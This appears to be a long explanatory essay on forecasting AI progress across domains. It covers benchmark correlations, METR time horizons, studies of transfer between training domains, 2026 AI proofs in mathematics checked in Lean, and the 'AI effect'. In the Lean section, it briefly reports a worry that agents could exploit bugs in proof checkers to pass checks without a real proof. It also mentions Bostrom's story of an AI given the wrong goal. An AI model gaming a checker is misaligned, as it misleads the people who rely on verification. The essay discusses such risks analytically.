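Epoch AI's capabilities index relies on the same pattern. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so the correlation depends little on whether two benchmarks cover the same subject.

Epoch AI's index puts models on one scale by fitting an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. The curve shows the expected score at each level of the index. If it is steep, a small rise in the index takes a model from a low score to a high one. Because all models share a scale, Epoch AI can compare models released years apart, even if the older one was only tested on benchmarks that are now too easy.

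A single capability index can't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension dominates the scores on 39 benchmarks, and examines the variation that remains after removing it. "Claudiness" refers to a pattern of relative strengths and weaknesses typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same index score can therefore be better at different tasks. The index also leaves out any ability that its benchmarks don't test.

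None of these statistics can be used to predict when AI will reach human level in a domain. Extracting a general factor starts by subtracting each test's average, which removes the information about how high the scores are. In the example with four models, subtracting 19 points from every science score would leave the general factor unchanged. To compare when AI will reach human level in different domains, we need a measure that relates each domain to human performance.

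### Time horizons: levels and growth rates

One such measure is a model's 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, defines this as the length of task the model is expected to have a 50% chance of completing. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, and the AI may work much faster.

METR's researchers time people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating its success rate to task length. The odds of failure typically rise about 1.8-fold each time the length doubles. A model with a one-hour horizon should then succeed on about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

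The time horizon of the best models on a set of mostly software tasks doubled about every 7 months from 2019, and perhaps every 4 months in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tests whether other domains followed the same trend, using published results from nine benchmarks.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
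| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

AI ability levels differ greatly between domains, but their growth rates are mostly similar. If two domains grow equally fast, the weaker one takes only a few years to reach the stronger one's current level, even when the gap is large. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years at one doubling every 4 months. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind mathematics and programming.

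A difference in growth rates matters much more. The following figures show how long different domains would take to reach a horizon of eight hours, or one working day:

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| 2 minutes | 2.6 years | 13 years |

Consider two domains where AI can complete tasks 50 times longer in one than in the other. If both improve quickly, AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a working day in both domains within two years of each other. If the weaker domain improves as slowly as self-driving did, it will reach that point more than 12 years after the stronger one.

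The similar growth rates may partly reflect which domains have benchmarks. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to train AI on them. People may also tend to write benchmarks for abilities that are about to improve. Only the self-driving data came from real use, and they showed the slowest progress. Self-driving may not be typical of real work, but the fast growth rates all come from domains well suited to AI.

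Many of the estimates are also rough, because METR had no human timings for several benchmarks and had to estimate how long the tasks would take. Time horizons also don't fit every domain. Questions about long videos are only somewhat harder for models than questions about short ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so its horizon would be many hours and would mean very little.

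A long horizon also doesn't mean that AI has passed the best humans. The people who set the standard were skilled but new to each task, as a freelancer would be. The tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that AI did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so we can no longer use them to tell how quickly the gap between the leading domain and the others is growing.

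### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, covers much more of the economy. The researchers had GPT-5 turn the US Department of Labor's list of tasks in each occupation into short written assignments, which they gave to 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with experience of the job, who weren't told that AI had written the answers, judged whether a manager would accept each one without changes. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

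Mertens and colleagues contrast two ways AI could take over work. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow group of tasks, then moves on to the next group. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at most tasks at once. They found a rising tide. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in nearly all groups of occupations.

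Success rates did differ between occupations:

| Job family | Acceptable answers, all models | Average task length |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Teaching and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

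Repair work ranks highest because the study covers only the parts of each job that a model can do in text. Mertens and colleagues kept tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which removed over a third of the original list. They also wrote each assignment so that it contained all the necessary information and needed no tools, files or conversation. Repair assignments could include drafting a maintenance schedule, for example, but not fixing a boiler.

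Task length also mattered much less than in METR's data. A tenfold increase in length lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's software tasks and found a slope about four times as steep, and leaving out the shortest tasks hardly changed it. They suspect the kind of work explains the difference. One mistake can ruin a long program, whereas a long report with a weak paragraph may still be acceptable. Their raters also saw only answers that the instructions limited to 700 words, and a reader may overlook an error that an automatic test would catch.

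### How far apart are the crossing dates?

The MIT results allow a rough estimate for written work. The odds of an acceptable answer rose about 1.4-fold a year. The odds were 2.2 times as high in repair as in law, which is a little over two years of progress at that pace. Across all 22 job families, the standard deviation comes to about 8 months. In the earlier example of 100 domains it was 8 years, and that spread was the main reason the average took so long to rise. If written work in different occupations really is this closely grouped, the average should rise about as fast as performance in a single occupation. (The spread between individual tasks must be wider, because each job family is an average of many.)

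Abilities in different domains can rise together but slowly. At 1.4-fold growth a year, going from a 10% success rate to 90% takes about 12 years. With a doubling time of 4 months, METR's figures for software imply that the success rate on tasks of a given length would rise by the same amount in about two and a half years. The MIT data end with models from August 2025, so they can't show whether progress on written work has sped up since.

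The weakest domain is much harder to predict. The general factor, Epoch AI's index and the MIT ratings are all based on tasks that language models can already attempt, so their agreement is little evidence about physical work or jobs that depend on long relationships with other people. METR notes that management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its benchmarks mostly leave out. METR also had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether weak domains usually catch up or stagnate. A domain that is 50 times behind could be two years late or more than a decade late, depending on its growth rate, which nobody has measured for most such domains.

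## Does training in one domain improve performance in others?

To test whether getting better at mathematics makes a model better at law, researchers take copies of one model, train each copy further in a single domain, and test it in others. Transfer is an improvement in a domain the copy didn't train on. In the most informative experiments, researchers also train a copy directly in the tested domain and compare its gain with the gain from transfer. These experiments can isolate the effect of training in one domain, which correlated scores can't do because developers change a model's size, data and training methods at the same time.

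### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared the two methods developers use after pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked solutions, which a larger model wrote in this study. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts.

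Huan and colleagues first surveyed more than 20 downloadable reasoning models. In the detailed results, all nine models trained by imitation had become worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had improved. Because these models also differed in their starting points and training data, the team then trained copies of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems.

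| Average score on four tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Both methods seemed to help with other reasoning, but imitation badly damaged the simpler abilities, perhaps because it carried over a style of deliberation suited to mathematics. When asked to write a resignation email, for example, the imitation-trained copy filled its reasoning with words like "Wait" and "Maybe".

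To measure transfer, they calculated each test's relative gain, meaning the rise in score divided by the original score, and then an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

For other reasoning, the index was 80 with reinforcement learning and 69 with imitation. Most of both figures came from one planning test, where the original model scored only 10.7 and the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 65.4, a relative gain of 511%. The gains on the other three tests were between 7% and 37%. Without the planning test, the index falls to about 15 for reinforcement learning and about zero for imitation.

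Dividing by the gain in mathematics also inflates the index when that gain is small. The highest index in the study, 742, belongs to a copy that imitated shorter solutions and improved by less than 5 points in mathematics. Reinforcement learning still does better than imitation, but the transfer is much weaker than the index suggests.

### The same training with a different model

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on Huan's mathematics data. The original Qwen model scored 54.3 in planning in their tests, so the earlier score of 10.7 probably reflects how the test was run more than an inability to plan. The table gives the change in points after reinforcement learning.

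| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | +12 | +2 |
| Planning | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Graduate-level science | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Using software tools | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Questions about a passage | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| Following instructions | −6.6 | −1.2 |

On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Gemma is a weak test of transfer, though, because it barely improved at mathematics. The largest gains were in answering questions about a passage, which needs little mathematics. Both models may have improved there by learning to give short, clear answers rather than by reasoning better.

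Ziheng Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in equal samples of Qwen's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that training keeps the strategies that best fit the training problems and drops the rest. If S is the set of strategies it keeps and M is the set that works on a new problem, the trained model's chance of choosing one that works is

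P(S and M) / P(S)

where P is the original model's probability. Suppose the original model uses strategy A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%, and mathematics training favours A and B. If only A works on a new problem, the chance of success doubles from 20% to 40%. If only C works, it falls from 50% to zero. The same training can therefore help in one domain and do harm in another, depending on what the model already tended to do.

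Results from real training are harder to interpret. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies could have been new, or too rare to show up in 16 attempts.

Later work has also weakened the case against imitation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that performance in other domains first falls, then recovers with longer training, so a short experiment can miss the benefit. Imitating long, verified solutions gave consistent gains in other reasoning domains but made the models less safe. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that imitation can match or beat reinforcement learning if the training data are suitable.

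### Which domains need their own training?

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains. They improved at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables mainly when trained on those tasks.

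Their explanation is that the models had seen a lot of mathematics, programming and science in pre-training, and almost any later practice helped them use it. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the pre-training data to test it. Difficulty also matters, because training in other domains raised scores much less on hard mathematics and programming tests than on easy ones.

The skills a model gains in training can be narrow. Existing models trained mainly on mathematics solved about 1% of a test of logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained two models on all six domains, and these scored 39% and 45%.

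In one comparison, a model trained on mostly hard mathematics problems scored 6 points higher on a difficult competition than one trained on problems of all levels, but 9 points lower on a basic programming test. If this holds more widely, progress in a domain from expert level to beyond the best humans may help other domains less than earlier progress does.

Other experiments disagree about even the closest pairs of domains. For a model with 24 billion parameters, *Magistral* (2025), a report from the French company Mistral, gives some of the best evidence for transfer:

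| Training | Gain in mathematics | Gain in programming |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 30.3 points | 15.6 points |
| Programming only | 17.5 points | 20.0 points |

Training on mathematics improved programming performance 78% as much as training on programming did. But *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics slightly worsened average performance in other domains, and that the gap between mathematics and those domains widened as training continued.

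Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that mathematics training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on one test of writing short programs from 70 to 82, but lowered its score on another from 65 to 39. After programming training, the model often gave mathematics answers in a format the scoring software couldn't read, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the model has lost an ability.

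In 2026, researchers continued to find that transfer depends on which domain a model is trained on and which it is tested on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training in one domain improved performance in another for nine of twelve such pairs. Training on mathematics helped in all three other domains, while training on database queries made mathematics performance worse. *Gym-V* (2026) found little transfer between visual games that take many turns, and training on one game sometimes hurt performance on another that needed a different strategy.

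For forecasting, a more important asymmetry is between verifiable domains and open-ended work, such as giving advice, where answers have no simple test of correctness. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on ordinary conversations, with a second model grading the answers, improved performance in mathematics and programming almost as much as training directly on mathematics. But training with an automatic checker soon stopped improving open-ended answers, whichever questions the model practised on. Progress in verifiable domains may therefore carry over poorly to work that machines can't easily check.

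### Results from larger models

The largest published experiments also gave mixed results. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training a model on more than 100,000 programming tasks in which it edits files and runs tests. The model's scores also rose in mathematics, in general reasoning and on other tasks that require a series of actions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), however, reports that reinforcement learning restricted to programming and web search did not improve scores on three general tests of tool use, while training on a varied set of artificial tasks improved them substantially.

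Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and planning schedules. None of the tasks involved programming. The model's success rate rose from 10% to 27.5% on similar office tasks not used in training, and from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair test.

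The software gain is too large to be explained by luck on a few tasks. The trained model solved 77 problems that the original had failed, and failed about 35 that the original had solved. It also ran formal tests in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as the original. These changes suggest that it had learned to check its work and keep track of a long task, which is useful in most jobs.

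However, this was a single training run by Surge AI, a company that sells training data. Before reinforcement learning, the model also imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, so it may have picked up some of these habits from Kimi. Ritchie and colleagues didn't train a copy on software for comparison, so we don't know how these gains compare with those from direct practice.

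Most of the other published experiments use models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Companies train their best models in many domains at once and seldom publish what each domain contributed. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found nearly the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to extrapolate to the leading models. Those models might learn more general skills from each domain, or they might gain less because they can already format answers and check their work.

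### What transfer would do to a forecast

If transfer is strong, a fast crossing in one domain suggests that others will improve soon afterwards, and crossing dates will move closer together. If transfer is weak, developers have to pay for practice tasks, graders and computing power separately in each domain, so the crossing dates depend much more on where they spend their money.

The amount of work needed also depends on whether gains from different domains add up. Suppose there are 100 domains, each needing one year of work by a team, and that work in any domain improves each of the others 30% as much.

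| How transfer works | Total work for 100 domains |
|---|---|
| No transfer | 100 team-years |
| Every domain passes on the same 30% | about 70 team-years |
| Gains from different domains add up | about 3 team-years |

In the middle case, training in each domain builds the same general habits, such as checking one's work. The first domain takes a full year, but each of the other 99 still takes 0.7 years. In the last case, training in each domain builds a different ability that is useful in all of them, so a little training in each is enough.

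The experiments look more like the middle case. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues also trained a copy on all six domains together. It trained on the same 3,000 problems as each specialised copy, plus 15,000 from the other five domains. If the gains had added up, it should have beaten the specialised copies easily, but it only matched them or did somewhat better. Choosing domains well could still save money. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that some domains help the rest far more than others do, and proposed a method that estimates this benefit during training and uses the more helpful domains more often.

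## What does AI's fast progress in mathematics say about other work?

The transfer experiments didn't track any domain beyond the level of the best humans, which the leading models reached in mathematics in 2026. AI solved its first fairly well-known open problem and, within six months, worked with a human partner to solve the most famous one. Whether AI will make similar progress in other work depends on how much of this success came from features unique to mathematics.

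### From the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its language models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

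In September OpenAI's AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems. *Scientific American* reported that the proof exposed a fundamental flaw in the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on a rival proof. The astrophysicist Adam Frank points out that people chose the problem and gave the AI the history of earlier work on it (*What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, 2026).

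On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Reports of the number range from about 370 to 722, mainly because some people counted problems and others counted papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give 722 papers on 372 problems. A partial catalogue, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), has a similar ratio, with 188 papers in 103 groups. Williams's figure of 706 is close to the number of papers, while *Quanta Magazine*'s figure of 377, repeated by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, is close to the number of problems. The small differences probably arose because OpenAI kept revising the collection. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, writes that each of the 722 manuscripts solved an important problem, which roughly doubles the true number of problems.

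OpenAI listed only 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved, and reported special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved about 6% of them.

People did very little of the work on most of these problems. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing use at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate to cost between $100 and $1,000.

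One result, about the zeta function, needed more than this standard procedure. The function's zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing region.

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his letter at length. The letter's timeline starts with one of OpenAI's October results and ends less than six weeks later. Alpöge writes that he came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas and guided Claude to the right setting for them, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

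Leech and colleagues recall that five years earlier, AI systems struggled with simple school word problems. By that measure, AI took about five years to cross the human range in proving theorems, compared with 49 in chess. The end date is debatable because an expert guided the Riemann proof, but the October results needed little guidance. *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) reports that other AI agents produced serious proofs in late November with no human input. The mathematician Kit Yates thinks people will remember the Riemann proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

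### What forecasters expected

Almost nobody expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in 2026. In August, after a version of Claude made progress on a related question about primes, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis itself.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Terence Tao, a leading mathematician | An AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 |
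| Metaculus, a forecasting site, in July | 2040s |
| Metaculus, a week before the proof | 2035 |
| Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records | 10% chance that any further million-dollar problem would fall by the end of the year |
| Claude | 0.05% chance within a 40-day window |

Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson came closer when someone asked him, at a dinner the night before the announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more (Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

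These five misses are a reason to take early dates for other work more seriously, though they aren't independent errors, since forecasters follow the same news and one another. How much earlier the dates should be depends on why mathematics moved so fast, and forecasters can easily overcorrect. Within a week of the proof, the chance on a betting market that somebody would settle P versus NP, another million-dollar problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

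### How Lean checks a proof

Written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, so instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also used.

A proof in Lean spells out every definition and step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, we define an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k, write our two numbers as 2m and 2n, and give m + n as the k for their sum. Lean then checks that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). If we give m + n + 1 instead, Lean rejects the proof. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that a small program called the kernel does the final checking, so mathematicians don't have to trust the much larger software around it.

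Over many years, hundreds of people or more built Mathlib, a shared library of more than two million lines of mathematics in Lean. A new proof can use any definition or theorem in it. Experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so it was hard to pass off a proof of something easier as a proof of the hypothesis.

For training, the kernel works as a free and tireless grader, which is how AlphaProof could learn from its own attempts.

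The kernel also makes long searches possible. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, the whole proof will be correct only about once in 23,000 attempts without a check. If the kernel tests each step and the model retries the failures, the model needs only about 1,010 attempts at single steps. In real proofs, a step can be correct and still lead nowhere. But Neuroskeptic makes the same point about the Riemann proof, where each smaller result that passed the check became a reliable basis for the next.

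Breitner reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. He had never seen an agent try this unless asked to. As a safeguard, dozens of people compiled the code for the Riemann proof, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. Several independent checkers then accepted it, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. All this took about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Few other fields, if any, seem able to check a work of that length so quickly.

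### Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue

Marcus argued in 2018 that success in Go justified little confidence about tasks unlike Go, and he makes a similar argument about the Riemann proof. He calls the proof amazing, but says that Alpöge's guidance was essential and that the work relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in a field like medicine (Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*). Both tools depend on formal checking, which is straightforward in mathematics and difficult almost everywhere else. The proof reminds him of Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a brilliant use of brute force that didn't generalise to much.

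His point about guidance is right for the Riemann hypothesis but much weaker for the October results, most of which needed a single prompt. Lean's role in those results is also less clear, since only 42% of the problems came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI said it would add more as it obtained them, so formal checking apparently came after many of the proofs. In the first four days OpenAI withdrew 3 proofs and repaired 14, which is fairly few for a collection only partly checked in Lean, so the model could evidently write sound proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

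OpenAI's system may still have learned to do so by practising with Lean. OpenAI disclosed too little about the training to settle this, as Marcus complained at the time. Marcus's *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) leaves open whether the system was a real step towards general AI or had "no generality whatsoever".

Deep Blue is a better comparison for the method than for the machine, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people also use Claude for programming and office work. Buckmaster also compared the Navier-Stokes result to Deep Blue, but he meant that the result marked a turning point in how people think about machines.

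Marcus's argument about the missing resources is stronger, though a library like Mathlib may be easier to replace than the kernel that checks proofs. The Riemann proof alone is about eight times as long as Mathlib, so AI can now write formal material in enormous quantities. But a model that wrote millions of lines about medicine would have no kernel to check which were true of patients.

### A warning sign named in advance

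Yudkowsky took the proof as a sign of danger. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that for three decades people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis as the "coal mine canary" for dangerous AI. He expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade but comes from a process that might soon produce weapons-grade uranium.

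Naming a problem in advance does guard against selection bias. After the earlier results, a sceptic could suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. That suspicion is harder to justify for a problem that people had singled out for decades because it seemed so hard.

However, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would work as a canary only if the abilities needed to find it also made an AI capable of other work. People chose the problem because it is hard, and that doesn't show whether an AI that solves it will be good at anything else. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, uses it in a story about an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to find a proof. The story illustrates the danger of giving an AI the wrong goal, and gives no reason to think that only a dangerous AI could succeed. Williams concedes that today's models might solve the hardest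 problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Marcus and Yudkowsky both think the method works where people can test the answers reliably. They disagree about how much important work meets that condition, and especially about whether AI research does.

AI seems further behind in explaining mathematical ideas well, which has no automatic test, than in proving theorems. Alpöge released no readable paper, and OpenAI promised better exposition in future releases. An open letter from leading mathematicians, which Frank quotes, calls solving problems only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight". The gap hints that AI may also progress more slowly in other work that can't be checked automatically, but the evidence is weak because the proofs were only weeks old and the companies were in a hurry to publish.

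### Fields that need new data

Neuroskeptic, a neuroscientist, expects physics to benefit quickly because so much of it depends on getting the mathematics right. Progress in biology and neuroscience depends on data and is almost never held up by a missing proof. Researchers in those fields can never be as certain of their data as they can be of a proof checked in Lean. An AI that builds on a doubtful experiment may go wrong at every later step without warning.

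Frank goes further and compares mathematics to chess, since both have formal rules that a machine can follow. Formal rules explain why answers are easy to check, but not why AI could suddenly find them. Computers had followed such rules for decades without coming close to resolving the Riemann hypothesis, because the rules allow countless valid steps and don't determine which ones are worth trying. His stronger point is that thinking alone can't reveal how an experiment will turn out.

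The more experiments a project needs, the less AI can speed it up. Suppose a study takes one year of thinking and four years of experiments done one after another. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total from five years to four. If it also chose experiments so well that half of them were unnecessary, the study would take two. Better reasoning would therefore speed up research even when experiments take most of the time, but not to anything like the pace of mathematics in 2026.

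### Paid freelance work

A more direct test of generality is whether AI also improved quickly at work that has no proof checker. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

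The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both a couple of months older, scored about 21%. On the original set of 240 projects, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is equivalent to going from 6 projects to 99.

| | Proving theorems | Freelance projects |
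|---|---|---|
| Level in 2025 | Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad (July) | 2.5% (October) |
| Level in November 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis, with an expert's guidance | 41.3% |
| Standard | Problems that nobody had solved | Work that a professional had delivered |
| Judge | Proof checkers and mathematicians | People comparing two pieces of work |

The two records measure different things. The Riemann proof shows the most that AI and an expert could do on one problem, while the index is an average over many projects. AI has passed the best humans at proving theorems, but professionals still did better on more than half of the freelance projects. (A second professional wouldn't score 100% either, because some of their work would be worse than the first one's, so AI could match professionals overall at some lower score.)

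Pace of improvement is a fairer comparison than level of performance, and AI did not obviously improve slowly at freelance work. Its odds of success rose about 27-fold in 13 months. The MIT study of written job tasks found a 1.4-fold rise a year up to August 2025, and METR's figures for software imply a roughly sixfold rise a year. If the odds for freelance work kept rising at the same rate, the score would reach 90% about ten months later. That forecast is fragile because many of the early failures were incomplete or unusable files, and developers can fix these faster than they can teach good design.

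A score of 41.3% is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is advancing only where a machine can check the answers. But it doesn't show that progress in mathematics caused the improvement. Companies train their models on many kinds of work at once, and may have trained them on design and animation too. OpenAI and Alpöge also used unreleased models for their proofs, so the scores of public models don't measure how well the unreleased ones would do at freelance work.

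The index also leaves out physical work, teamwork and projects that require talking with a client. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract, and the index doesn't test negotiation. It therefore provides useful evidence about AI's average ability in digital work with a clear brief, but almost none about AI's weakest abilities.

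To find out how much training on mathematics contributed, a company could score one of its leading models on freelance projects before and after training it only on proofs. It could then compare the gain with the gain from the same amount of training on freelance work.

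## Does the AI effect hide progress or correct a mistake?

When Marcus compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory, he was following a long tradition. After many AI successes, some people have decided that the task needed less intelligence than they had thought, a tendency called the AI effect. People who do this to protect a belief that machines can't think will underestimate how far AI has come. But if the successes came from narrow tricks, dismissing them makes forecasts of general capability more accurate.

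### Where the idea comes from

In *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, Pamela McCorduck writes that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, a chorus of critics replied, "That's not thinking" (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2016). She also noticed that other disciplines absorb the programs that work, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved.

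The best-known summary of the AI effect is a saying from about 1970 that Douglas Hofstadter credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler says in *CV*, a page on his website, that his words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He meant that many people define humanity partly by its intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence.

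The popular version of Tesler's theorem, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," is about what people call AI. People now treat text recognition, once a central problem in AI, as ordinary software, but they can do that without changing their minds about what intelligence is. Tesler's own wording was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Anyone who accepted that as a definition could never admit that a machine was intelligent, whatever it did.

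Brooks complained in 2002 that once researchers understand a piece of intelligence, people call it just computation. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, suggested a reason in *Why People Think Computers Can't*. Most people think creativity is a gift that nobody can explain, and they assume that somebody can explain anything a machine does. These beliefs imply that no machine can be creative, but by the same reasoning, people would stop being creative once neuroscientists understood the brain.

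### Hofstadter changes his mind about chess

Near the end of his 1979 book, Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could do it would have general intelligence, and might tell its opponent that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes this prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

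Mitchell describes Hofstadter's reasons in a 2019 book, in a passage reproduced in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. The best chess programs of the mid-1970s played like good amateurs. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player, had persuaded Hofstadter that experts choose moves by recognising kinds of position, while programs search through enormous numbers of moves. Hearst thought that programs would never play at the highest level without a general ability to recognise patterns and abstract concepts.

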